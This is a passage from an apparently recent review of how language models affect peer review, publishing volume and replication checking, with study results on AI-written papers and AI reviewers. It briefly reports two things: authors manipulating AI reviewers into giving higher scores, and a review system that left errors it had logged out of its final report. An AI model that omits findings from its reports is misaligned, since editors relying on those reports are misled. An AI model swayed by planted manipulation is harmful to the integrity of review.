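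Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research, but papers with such prose did badly, which suggests that it didn't disguise the weakness from reviewers. Complex prose now goes with better papers when a person wrote them and worse papers when an LLM helped, so a reader who can't tell which papers used an LLM learns little from it about their quality. Publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality for preprints from 2023 onwards, since journals were still reviewing many of them.

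Gartenberg and colleagues use the same score but treat a low value as bad writing. By January 2026, abstracts submitted to *Organization Science* were 1.28 standard deviations harder to read than five years earlier, and those with more AI text had longer words, more jargon and less hedging. The loss of hedging could matter for replicability, because a "may" sometimes reflects an author's real doubt about a result, and reviewers have less reason to question the result if an LLM has removed that word.

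References to papers that do not exist are now a sign to editors that a submission was prepared carelessly. The journal Cyberpsychology began counting these in summer 2025, and rejected 9% of that year's submissions and 7% of those in the first half of 2026 for problems with invented references. Authors can avoid such rejections by checking their references, which takes much less work than checking an analysis.

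### AI-written papers in front of editors and reviewers

The best-known trial of fully AI-written papers took place in machine learning. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and three papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

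Ordinary submissions to *Organization Science* provide evidence from a field closer to behavioural science. Gartenberg and colleagues took the manuscripts the journal had received since ChatGPT's release, ran their abstracts through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, and followed the manuscripts through the editorial process. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Editors sent to reviewers | Editors invited a revision | Invited, among reviewed papers with a decision |
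|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 56% | 11.9% | 23% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 61% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 43% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 30% | 3.2% | 15% |

Of the 473 manuscripts in the last row, 144 reached reviewers and 15 received an invitation to revise. Most rejections were desk rejections, in which an editor turns down a manuscript without consulting specialists. Among the reviewed papers that had a decision, those with the most AI text had about two thirds the success rate of those with the least.

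Gartenberg and colleagues say the editors probably did not recognise the text as AI-written and were reacting to weak papers. When the researchers compared manuscripts by the same author, the amount of AI text no longer made a significant difference to the decision. So AI text seems to be mainly a sign of authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway.

That supports the claim that LLMs have increased weak submissions more than strong ones, which the argument depends on. Another of their comparisons supports it too. They paired business schools that had published equally often in leading journals before 2005, when the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by such publications. Schools whose output rose most after the ranking started also increased their submissions more after ChatGPT's release, and all of that extra increase was in manuscripts with noticeable AI text. This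 is a rough measure of incentives, but the result suggests that part of the growth comes from people under pressure to publish more.

*Organization Science* rejects sound studies that add little to theory, though, so a rejected paper is not necessarily flawed. Pangram also examines only the prose, so if a researcher had an agent try 300 analyses and wrote up the best one by hand, the paper would appear in the table's first row.

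Rejected papers can also be published elsewhere. The task force found that other journals had published 1.9% of the rejected manuscripts with over 70% AI text, compared with 0.8% of those with under 15%. None of the AI-heavy papers were in selective journals. These percentages represent only about 8 and 33 papers, and many of the other rejected manuscripts may still be under review.

### Six papers on one finding

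The clearest case of mass production comes from health research. The public-health figures Comerford used are about papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey with free public data. According to Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’* (2025), researchers at the University of Surrey found that many of these papers analysed a narrow part of the dataset with little justification, which can be a sign of p-hacking.

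In a later study, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues searched for NHANES papers that linked the same factor to the same health outcome in the same population. They found 411, including 3 from 2021, 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. The total number of NHANES papers only doubled between 2022 and 2024. One link, between chronic kidney disease and a score based on diet and lifestyle, appeared six times in a year. In 67 cases, the journal that published the redundant paper had already published a paper on the same link.

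The counts alone do not show that authors used LLMs. To find out whether LLMs could produce such papers, three members of the team each had an LLM rewrite a published NHANES article. They also changed the survey years and adjusted the numbers to match. Each paper took about two hours. They then ran the papers through iThenticate, the plagiarism checker that many publishers use. It found overlaps of 26%, 19% and 14% with existing texts, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, the level that the team treated as a warning sign.

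The test shows that software that looks for copied wording can miss a copied finding. The researchers did not submit the three manuscripts to a journal, so whether they would have passed review is untested.

Duplicates also make a finding look better replicated than it is. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers reporting that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, and the more careful one had 2. The three papers share any flaws in the survey, so counting them as three separate confirmations would overstate the evidence. Behavioural scientists could make the same mistake, since they also use large public surveys, such as the General Social Survey in the United States.

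### Why saving time may not make papers better

If LLMs take over the tedious parts of research, scientists may not spend the time they save on improving each study. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why this could happen even if LLMs cost nothing and add no mistakes. The model comes from research on how foraging animals decide when the food in one place has become scarce enough to make moving on worthwhile.

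A researcher in the model first spends a fixed time finding out how valuable a project is, and then either drops it or develops it. Development starts with the work that any publishable paper needs, such as making figures and formatting. After that comes optional refinement, such as a follow-up experiment or deeper statistical analysis. Each additional week of refinement improves the paper less than the week before. The researcher does best to continue until

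v·u′(t) = λ

Here *v* is the project's value and *u*(*t*) is the share of that value the researcher has realised after *t* weeks of work, so the left side is the gain from a little more work. The right side, λ, is the researcher's average gain per week across all projects. Any tool that helps researchers finish projects faster raises λ, so they give up more by spending another week polishing an old paper.

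An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that all projects are equally valuable, that discovery and required work together take ten weeks, and that *b* weeks of refinement realise 1 − e^(−b/4) of a project's value. The researcher's best choices are then:

| What AI does | Weeks of refinement per paper | Share of value realised | Papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 80% | 3.1 |
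| Halves the time for discovery and required work | 5.0 | 71% | 5.2 |
| Doubles the speed of refinement | 4.2 | 88% | 3.7 |
| Doubles the speed of everything | 3.3 | 80% | 6.3 |

Papers become less thorough if AI speeds up discovery or required work, and more thorough if it speeds up refinement. If AI doubles the speed of all three, researchers produce twice as many papers, each as thorough as before.

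The model's prediction depends on which tasks AI speeds up most. Drafting text and formatting references are mostly required work, which suggests that chatbots have made papers less thorough. Coding agents are harder to classify. An agent that fits 100 models in 15 minutes makes refinement much faster if the researcher uses it to check whether a result holds up. But a researcher can also use it to search for a result. This speeds up p-hacking, which the model does not include.

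Duede and colleagues also find that the two kinds of saving affect which projects get written up. Faster discovery makes researchers choosier because they lose less by starting again, while less required work makes them less choosy because modest projects become worth writing up. The modest projects that researchers now abandon probably include many studies that found nothing. Publishing these would reduce the bias towards significant results, if journals accepted them.

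### When reviewers' time runs out

Authors also have to decide where to send a paper. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models a selective journal that has room for a fixed share of papers, and authors who have a rough idea of how good their own work is. They submit if their chance of acceptance, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of submitting. If the reward is five times the cost, they submit when their chance is above 20%, and if it is ten times the cost, they submit when their chance is above 10%.

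This can start a feedback loop:

1. Submissions rise, so editors ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones.
2. Reviews become less accurate.
3. Weaker papers have a better chance of getting in, so more authors try, and submissions rise again.

LLMs strengthen this loop if they make submitting less work, for instance by adapting a rejected manuscript to the next journal's requirements. If authors knew exactly how good their papers were and could try any number of journals, every paper worth submitting would eventually get published. Reviewers would then improve the literature only by making rejection likely enough that people with weaker papers didn't submit them. That deterrent weakens when submitting takes less work.

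The loop requires review to become less accurate as reviewers' workload rises, which Bergstrom and Gross assume rather than measure. In their model, less accurate review makes authors and reviewers worse off but can raise or lower the average quality of published papers, so it doesn't always harm readers. Desk rejection helps everyone when there is one journal and its editors are reasonably good judges. Journals that share a pool of reviewers will probably desk-reject too few papers, because each gains from an extra review while the added workload affects them all.

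*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents an economic model in which checking research is the scarce resource. The editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good it is. Ambitious work used to be hard to produce, which discouraged weak researchers from imitating strong ones. As it gets easier to produce, telling strong papers from weak ones takes more reviewing time, and more of that time goes to weak papers. Reviewers volunteer according to how much useful science they expect to confirm, so they start to review less. Past a certain point, making research easier to produce stops increasing the amount of verified knowledge and can reduce it. That reduction would never happen if the editor could observe quality directly.

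In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) studies which papers readers check when they cannot check all of them. Readers know each author's reputation, the probability that the author's papers are correct. They ignore authors with low reputations, trust those with high ones and check the rest. Suppose that using a wrong result does twice as much harm as using a right one does good. If the burden of checking a paper equals a fifth of the value of a right result, readers check authors whose papers are correct between 20% and 90% of the time. If it equals half that value, they check only those between 50% and 75%. As papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention. This makes checking more burdensome and narrows the range until readers rely on reputation alone.

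For journals, this would mean rejecting unknown authors unread and accepting famous ones with little scrutiny. An experiment that Kuhle cites suggests that reviewers already favour famous authors. When a paper named only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it named only the junior co-author. In Kuhle's model, the trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking papers by a larger proportion than the effort of writing them.

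### Have reviews become shorter or worse?

If scrutiny fell, reviewers could write shorter reviews or pay less attention to data, journals could use fewer reviewers per paper, and editors could rate the reviews lower. The most direct test would be to repeat the three planted-error trials described earlier, which all took place at medical journals before ChatGPT existed. Behavioural journals have published data on some of the less direct measures.

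Gartenberg and colleagues examined 10,389 reviews and found that the share containing AI text had risen above 30%. They compared reviews of the same manuscript while allowing for differences between reviewers. The average review was about 1,120 words long, and they estimated that a fully AI-written review would be about 27 words longer than a human one, a difference well within chance. But the AI-written reviews used more words about theory and fewer about data, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case.

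This is the closest thing to evidence of weaker scrutiny at a behavioural journal, since many of the flaws that harm replicability are in the data. But it is weak, because counting words like "sample" and "panel" does not measure whether a reviewer found a flaw, and papers with more AI-written reviews were no more or less likely to be rejected.

*Organization Science* kept the number of papers per reviewer from rising, despite 42% more submissions, by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year and reject many of them immediately.

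Editors at *Cyberpsychology* rated reviews of 2025 submissions more highly than reviews of the previous year's submissions. They judged 5% to be poor, down from 13%, and gave the top mark to 53%, up from 47%. They also needed fewer invitations per paper, 21 instead of 27, although 86% of invitations still produced no review. The ratings cover only about 250 reviews and do not measure how many flaws the reviewers caught, but the improvement is the opposite of what the feedback loop predicts.

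The loop had little chance to start, because the editors sent few of the extra papers to reviewers. They desk-rejected 87% of submissions in 2025 and 91% in the first half of 2026. In 2025 they received about 280 more manuscripts than in 2024 but sent out only seven more, 100 instead of 93. At the 2024 rate, they would have sent out about 50 more. They say that fewer submissions were good enough. They may also have become stricter because they knew how hard reviewers are to find, in which case they were turning away some sound papers too.

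ScholarOne's figures suggest that other journals are doing the same. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on the system grew by 72%, while total decisions grew by 43%. This protects reviewers but gives editors more to do in less time. Cyberpsychology decided 53% of its 2025 submissions within ten days, down from 70% in 2024. Editors can quickly reject a paper with invented references or a poor design, but they are no more likely than reviewers to notice p-hacking.

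Reviewers seem to be doing about as much reviewing as before, which is more than people often suppose. Achim cites industry data from one submission system in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number of reviews stayed about the same. Most of the decline in the acceptance rate came before LLMs could have had much effect on submissions.

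Machine learning is an example of what can happen when submissions grow much faster than they have at behavioural journals. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analyses public ratings from ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027. Between 2023 and 2025, disagreement between reviewers of the same paper fell slightly and reviewers remained just as confident, but the papers became harder to tell apart. Clear accepts fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%, and 60% of the 2025 ratings were just above or just below the acceptance threshold. It is unclear from the ratings whether the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

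Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated each year's conference. They defined the best papers as the 32% that would rank highest if a very large number of reviewers rated every paper. These papers made up 67.5% of the simulated acceptances for 2023, 63.9% for 2026 and 58.5% for 2027. Noisier ratings explain less than one percentage point of the drop between 2026 and 2027. The rest came from reducing the average number of reviews per paper from 3.9 to 3.1 and the number of rating levels from six to four.

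There is little sign that individual reviewers at ICLR became careless. Selection suffered most when each paper got fewer reviews and a coarser rating. Arbuzov and colleagues measure quality by what reviewers would agree on, so their results do not show whether more flawed papers got in. They estimate that restoring the lost reviews for 2027 would take about 50 working years of researchers' time and raise the 58.5% only to 60.8%.

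A behavioural journal that ran short of reviewers could face the same choice between fewer reviews per paper and much longer delays. *Organization Science* avoided that choice by finding dozens of extra editors. Dahl points out that small journals, where submissions are growing fastest, often depend on part-time editors and volunteers. These journals are the most likely to have reduced their checks, and the figures from two better-staffed journals are a poor guide to them.

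## AI in peer review

Language models have added to reviewers' work, but they can also do some of it. A model can read a manuscript and write a report in minutes, often for less than a dollar. A reviewer may let a model write the whole report, or may read the paper, ask a model about possible problems and then write the report personally. A journal may also run its own AI check on each submission and pass the results to editors, reviewers or authors. Which of these uses is chosen matters for the detection rate, because a model can either replace a person's reading of the paper or add to it.

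### How common AI reviewing is

Most figures on AI use in peer review come from machine learning, where some conferences publish their reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) summarises an early analysis which estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. The same analysis found no significant sign of ChatGPT use in reviews for Nature's journals. Pangram, the company whose detector *Organization Science* used, classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

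The 21% probably includes some reviews that people partly wrote. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's detector often labels mixed human and AI writing as simply AI. Pangram reports that the detector flags only about one in 10,000 texts written entirely by people as AI.

Detectors cannot identify reviewers who ask a model for a list of errors and then describe those errors in their own words, but surveys can. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI while reviewing. For journals close to behavioural science, the best figure is still the share of over 30% that Gartenberg and colleagues found at *Organization Science*.

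Bans have not stopped reviewers from using AI. The machine-learning conference ICML rejected about 500 submissions in March 2026 because researchers who had to review in return for submitting had broken a rule against using AI, according to *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Checks run by journals are newer. The AI conference AAAI gave every paper in its 2026 main review an AI report. Litvak (2026) notes in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add reports from Refine, a commercial AI reviewer, to their journals' submission process.

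None of these figures measures how carefully reviewers still read. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI makes it easy to produce an acceptable report. In the model, people who would once have declined an invitation to review now accept it, so the pool of reviewers grows while their average effort falls. Editors would at first see this as an improvement. The easier recruitment and higher ratings at *Cyberpsychology* would fit this model if editors mistook fluent reports for careful ones.

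### Paid experts against a model

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with people reviewing under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on manuscripts before journal submission. The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received high or very high quality. Claude reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the experts and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

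King and Worthington had GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judge which review in each pair was better. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only when it chose the same review both times. The AI review won 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect being judged. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript. Since one AI model may favour another's prose, the human verdicts matter more. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing who had written which review, and they also preferred the AI review in the large majority of cases. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones.

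This does not give a detection rate, because nobody knew which flaws the manuscripts contained. The experts also had a different job from journal reviewers, since RapidPeer asks them to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, sees the study as limited evidence that AI can improve papers as reviewers do, but thinks that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and reviewers the editor trusts.

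Scientists who judged AI criticisms one at a time found more mistakes in them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, all in the physical, biological and health sciences. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

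| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points tended to matter more. Part of that advantage comes from the design, which limited AI reviews to five points but let human reviews be any length. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that met all three standards, about twice as many as GPT-5.2 (259). King and Worthington used a newer model, which may be one reason their AI reviews were more accurate than the human ones.

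### The AAAI-26 pilot

These comparisons took place outside real reviewing, but at AAAI the AI reviews reached the people who made the decisions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* how their system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day, for less than $1 each. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score.

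In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

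Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written, so their ratings may reflect their views on AI as well as the quality of the reviews. The most useful figure for the detection rate is that only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, because a warning can't stop a flawed paper unless someone acts on it. But reviewers may have already noticed many of the AI's points or rightly dismissed them.

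### Do the preferred reviews find the flaws?

Litvak listed 62 types of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that outperformed the paid experts, caught 52 of the 100. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, the commercial service Reviewer3, caught 30.

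An AI review that is rated better than human reviews in almost every comparison can still miss about half of the errors in a paper. The human reviews may have missed more, since when medical journals tested reviewers with papers containing planted errors, each reviewer found only a quarter to a third of the major ones.

Three other teams have run similar tests outside psychology. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on altered papers from the previous year's conference.

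| Test | Material | Best system | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 psychology papers | 71% | 30% for the worst system, 93% for all systems together |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers from eight fields | 72% | 83% for six models together |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers | 71% | 12% for the weakest frontier model with a one-sentence prompt |
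| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 errors in 15 machine-learning papers | 81% | under 3% for two small models trained to review |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 errors in AI conference papers | 64% | 43% for a single prompt |

None of these teams gave the altered papers to human reviewers, and a comparison with the medical trials is biased in the models' favour. People stop listing errors once they have found a fatal one, while GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers. Models also planted most of the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may choose mistakes that other models easily notice. Even so, the gap is large enough that a good current model probably catches more of the visible errors than a typical reviewer.

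How well a model finds errors in a paper depends heavily on the prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report on each astrophysics paper, which is roughly what a hurried reviewer would do. GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. With a prompt of nearly a thousand lines, Gemini caught 37%. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 found flaws better when asked to look for errors than when asked for a review.

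A general review can leave out errors that the model has found. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system, built on a small model, mentioned only 27% of the errors. It had recorded some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review.

#### Errors of omission

Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. He had removed the preregistration details from one paper, along with the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged that there might be unreported measures, although a careful psychologist should.

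This gap matters more for replicability than its size suggests, because the flaw in a p-hacked paper is usually an omission too. Nguyen and colleagues' best system caught 85% of errors in experimental design and analysis, including p-hacking, but they had to write each error into the text for a reviewer to find. In Gunsilius and colleagues' minimum-wage test, where the flaw was selective choice of analysis, an AI reviewer passed nearly every one.

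#### False alarms

A system could catch every flaw by objecting to everything, so its usefulness also depends on how often its objections are wrong. Litvak did not measure this. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. The other comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, raise trivial points or be mistaken.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured the false-positive rate by having each system review unaltered copies of the papers. It was below 10% for most systems, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. Other models judged which criticisms were false, and they assessed only clear-cut claims. The human experts in Kim and colleagues' study rejected more of the AI criticisms, between 14% and 18%. At a 14% error rate, a review with five criticisms has about an even chance of containing at least one that is wrong.

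Users of a public reviewing tool had similar complaints. Of the 283 comments these users voted down, Nguyen and colleagues classed 39% as false positives and 17% as trivial. Editors therefore can't reject a paper just because an AI report lists problems. Someone has to decide which problems are real, and this uses up some of the time the report saved.

#### Errors that nobody planted

Tests on real mistakes are rarer. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked several systems to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. One was a famous 1985 paper by Jean Tirole. Every system at first endorsed its result, and conceded the gap in the proof only after Toda steered it there. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error in another paper on the first prompt and correctly proved the original claim, but a correction had been in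 print for three years and the model may have seen it.

These are errors in mathematical proofs, which few psychology papers contain, and models have improved at mathematics since June. The more general lesson is that asking about a particular step gets a better answer than asking whether a result is correct, and a reviewer needs some expertise to know which step to ask about.

### Reviewers who share a model

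If both reviewers of a paper consult the same model, they may notice and miss the same things. In Litvak's test, running a model three times on the same paper caught no additional errors, whereas combining different models raised the number caught from 71 to 91 of the 100 errors. Different models also miss some of the same errors. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

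Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairings, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Length explains part of the gap, because two long lists of criticisms have many more pairings that could not possibly match. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar "hivemind effect", in which AI reviews resemble each other far more than human reviews do.

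The effect on the detection rate depends on whether the reviewers still read the paper. Suppose a reviewer working alone has a 30% chance of catching a flaw visible in the manuscript, as in the earlier example, and a model has either a 60% or a 30% chance. Suppose also that the reviewers raise every real flaw the model finds.

| How two reviewers work | Flaw caught, if the model catches 60% | Flaw caught, if the model catches 30% |
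|---|---|---|
| Neither uses a model | 51% | 51% |
| Both submit the same model's report without reading the paper | 60% | 30% |
| One submits a model's report, the other reads the paper without AI | 72% | 51% |
| Both read the paper and consult the same model | 80% | 66% |
| Both read the paper and consult different, independent models | 92% | 76% |

When two reviewers use the same model, the gain is smaller but does not disappear, as long as both keep reading. With a weak model, reviewers who stop reading do worse than they would unaided. The figures also assume that consulting a model does not change what a reviewer looks for, which Gans (2026) doubts in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*. Two reviewers who see the same AI report may investigate the same few issues and repeat its mistakes, so the editor learns less from the second review. Gans argues that giving the report to only one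 reviewer can be better. Holding it back until both reviews are in does not fully solve the problem, because reviewers who know what the AI will check can leave those points to it.

Gans also describes how a journal could test this without knowing the true quality of any manuscript. The journal would randomly choose which reviewers receive the AI report, then compare how much they disagree. The test requires the journal to control the AI. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a summary of a paper on the same problem, argues for checks run by journals for the same reason. Editors can choose the tool, record how reviewers use it and see whether it changes their behaviour, none of which they can do when reviewers use chatbots privately.

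### Higher scores

The models do worse at recommending whether to accept a paper. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

Real reviews have shown a milder version of this. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites research that found at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were LLM-assisted, and that these tended to give higher scores. But *Organization Science* saw no such effect on rejections. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that authors can also manipulate AI reviewers into giving better scores.

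Editors learn more from the problems a model lists than from its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues paired machine-learning papers that had been received very well with ones received very badly, judged by citations, awards and reviewers' scores. GPT-5.5 made more comments on the worse-received paper in 83% of pairs. Editors who use a model to find problems and leave the decision to people avoid much of the model's leniency.

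### The illusion of understanding

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett discussed roles for AI in science, including that of an arbiter that evaluates research in place of human reviewers. They argued that the greater danger lies in trusting AI tools that seem to work. Because people often mistake knowledge they can consult for knowledge they have, scientists who rely on AI may overestimate how well they understand a finding. They may also come to ask only the questions that AI can answer, and take its judgements as neutral when these reflect the data and people behind it. If a whole field adopts the same tools, it becomes a monoculture in which scientists produce more research but understand less.

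In peer review, the argument is that AI can give editors false reassurance. When an AI report covers statistics, design and citations in detail and finds only small problems, the paper looks well checked, even though the report could not have shown that the authors tried thirty analyses. Before AI, an editor might have worried that nobody had looked closely. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that reviewers who rely on AI will gradually lose the skill of reviewing.

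One reply is that human peer review already creates this illusion, since readers treat published findings as checked even though reviewers miss many flaws. Another is that AI can widen what reviewers consider. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and experts judged 82% of those correct. Researchers can also plant errors to measure what an AI reviewer misses, as Litvak did, which is harder to do with thousands of individual human reviewers.

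These replies are more convincing for a reviewer who consults a model than for one who submits a report the model wrote. Someone who has read the paper can judge an unfamiliar criticism and may learn from it. The AAAI results suggest that reviewers who write their own reports do not defer much to AI, since 56% said the AI review had not changed their evaluation. There is no similar evidence about editors who receive only AI-written reports, perhaps without knowing it, and Messeri and Crockett's worry applies most strongly to them.

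### Which way the detection rate moves

AI can help reviewers catch considerably more of the flaws visible in a manuscript if journals or reviewers use a strong model, ask it for errors instead of a verdict, and have people who know the subject read the paper and check the model's objections. Reviewers catch fewer flaws if they use AI mainly to avoid reading the paper, particularly with a weaker model. Both are happening, and no journal has published data showing which effect is larger.

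AI review does little to catch flaws that leave no trace in the manuscript. Suppose half of all submissions are flawed, and half of those have hidden flaws. Journals reject papers with hidden flaws at the same 40% rate as sound papers. If AI raises the rejection rate for papers with visible flaws from 60% to 90%, the rejection rate for all flawed papers rises from 50% to 65%, and the flawed share of published papers falls from 45% to 37%. If false alarms also raised the rejection rate for sound papers and those with hidden flaws from 40% to 50%, the flawed share would stay at about 37%, but journals would publish a sixth fewer sound papers.

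Authors can run the same checks before they submit, and some mathematicians already do. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) charts the results of an AI check for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints. The check found nothing wrong in 36% of those posted before August 2026 and in 61% of those posted in August and September. The share with a major error fell from 6% to 1.5%, though the later figure represents only two papers.

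If behavioural scientists do the same, fewer submissions will contain mistakes a reader could see. That would improve the literature, but it would also remove some of the signs that now lead reviewers to reject careless work. The remaining flawed papers would mostly have problems in their data, code or unreported analyses.

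## Checking published data and code with AI

Some flaws that can't be seen in a manuscript are visible in its data and code. Several economics journals have long required authors to publish a replication package, which contains the data and code behind a paper's results, and some psychology journals now encourage it. Few readers open these packages. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) points out that checking someone else's work takes a long time, is hard to publish and can damage the checker's career, while everyone shares the benefit.

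Coding agents could make published data and code much easier to check, which is the best reason to expect AI to ease the replication crisis. Flawed papers that get past reviewers would then do less harm because someone would soon find the flaws. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a researcher who had Claude Code reanalyse their own study expects papers to face far more scrutiny, since one graduate student might do in a summer what once took a large project years. In *The Replication Engine*, Abel Brodeur (Institute for Replication) and Barbarioli argue for building the necessary infrastructure.

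### What an agent does with a replication package

A thorough check has five steps:

1. The agent reads the paper and the package's instructions, and works out which script produces which table.
2. It runs the scripts. If they fail, it installs missing software, corrects file locations and tries again.
3. It compares the output with the numbers in the paper.
4. It reads the code, looking for mistakes and for anything that differs from the paper's methods section.
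5. It changes the analysis, for instance by dropping a control variable or excluding fewer participants, to see whether the conclusion holds.

Rerunning a paper's code and comparing the output with the published results tests reproducibility, while changing the analysis tests robustness. The code also needs to be read, because faulty code can reproduce the published results. Suppose a well-being questionnaire has ten questions, three of them negatively worded, so the analyst must reverse those three answers before adding up the score. If the script reverses only two, rerunning it still gives the published numbers. An AI agent will find the mistake only if it compares the script with the questionnaire.

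AI agents can already do much of the routine work of checking published data and code. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), Xu and Yang ran an automated workflow on 92 studies, mostly from political science, that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating cause and effect from observational data. The workflow reproduced the targeted estimates, up to three per paper, for 87% of the studies. The failures came from incomplete replication packages. People had reproduced at least one estimate by hand in 67 of the 92 studies, so this sample was easier than a random one.

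### An experiment with 2024 chatbots

The only large randomised study of using AI to check published data and code is already out of date. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at events between February and November 2024. Each team received an article from economics, political science or psychology with its replication package, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

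Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-4o at the time) however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, data or code themselves. ChatGPT could run Python, but the original analyses were in Stata or R, so when its own attempts failed, a person had to run the code it suggested.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
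|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
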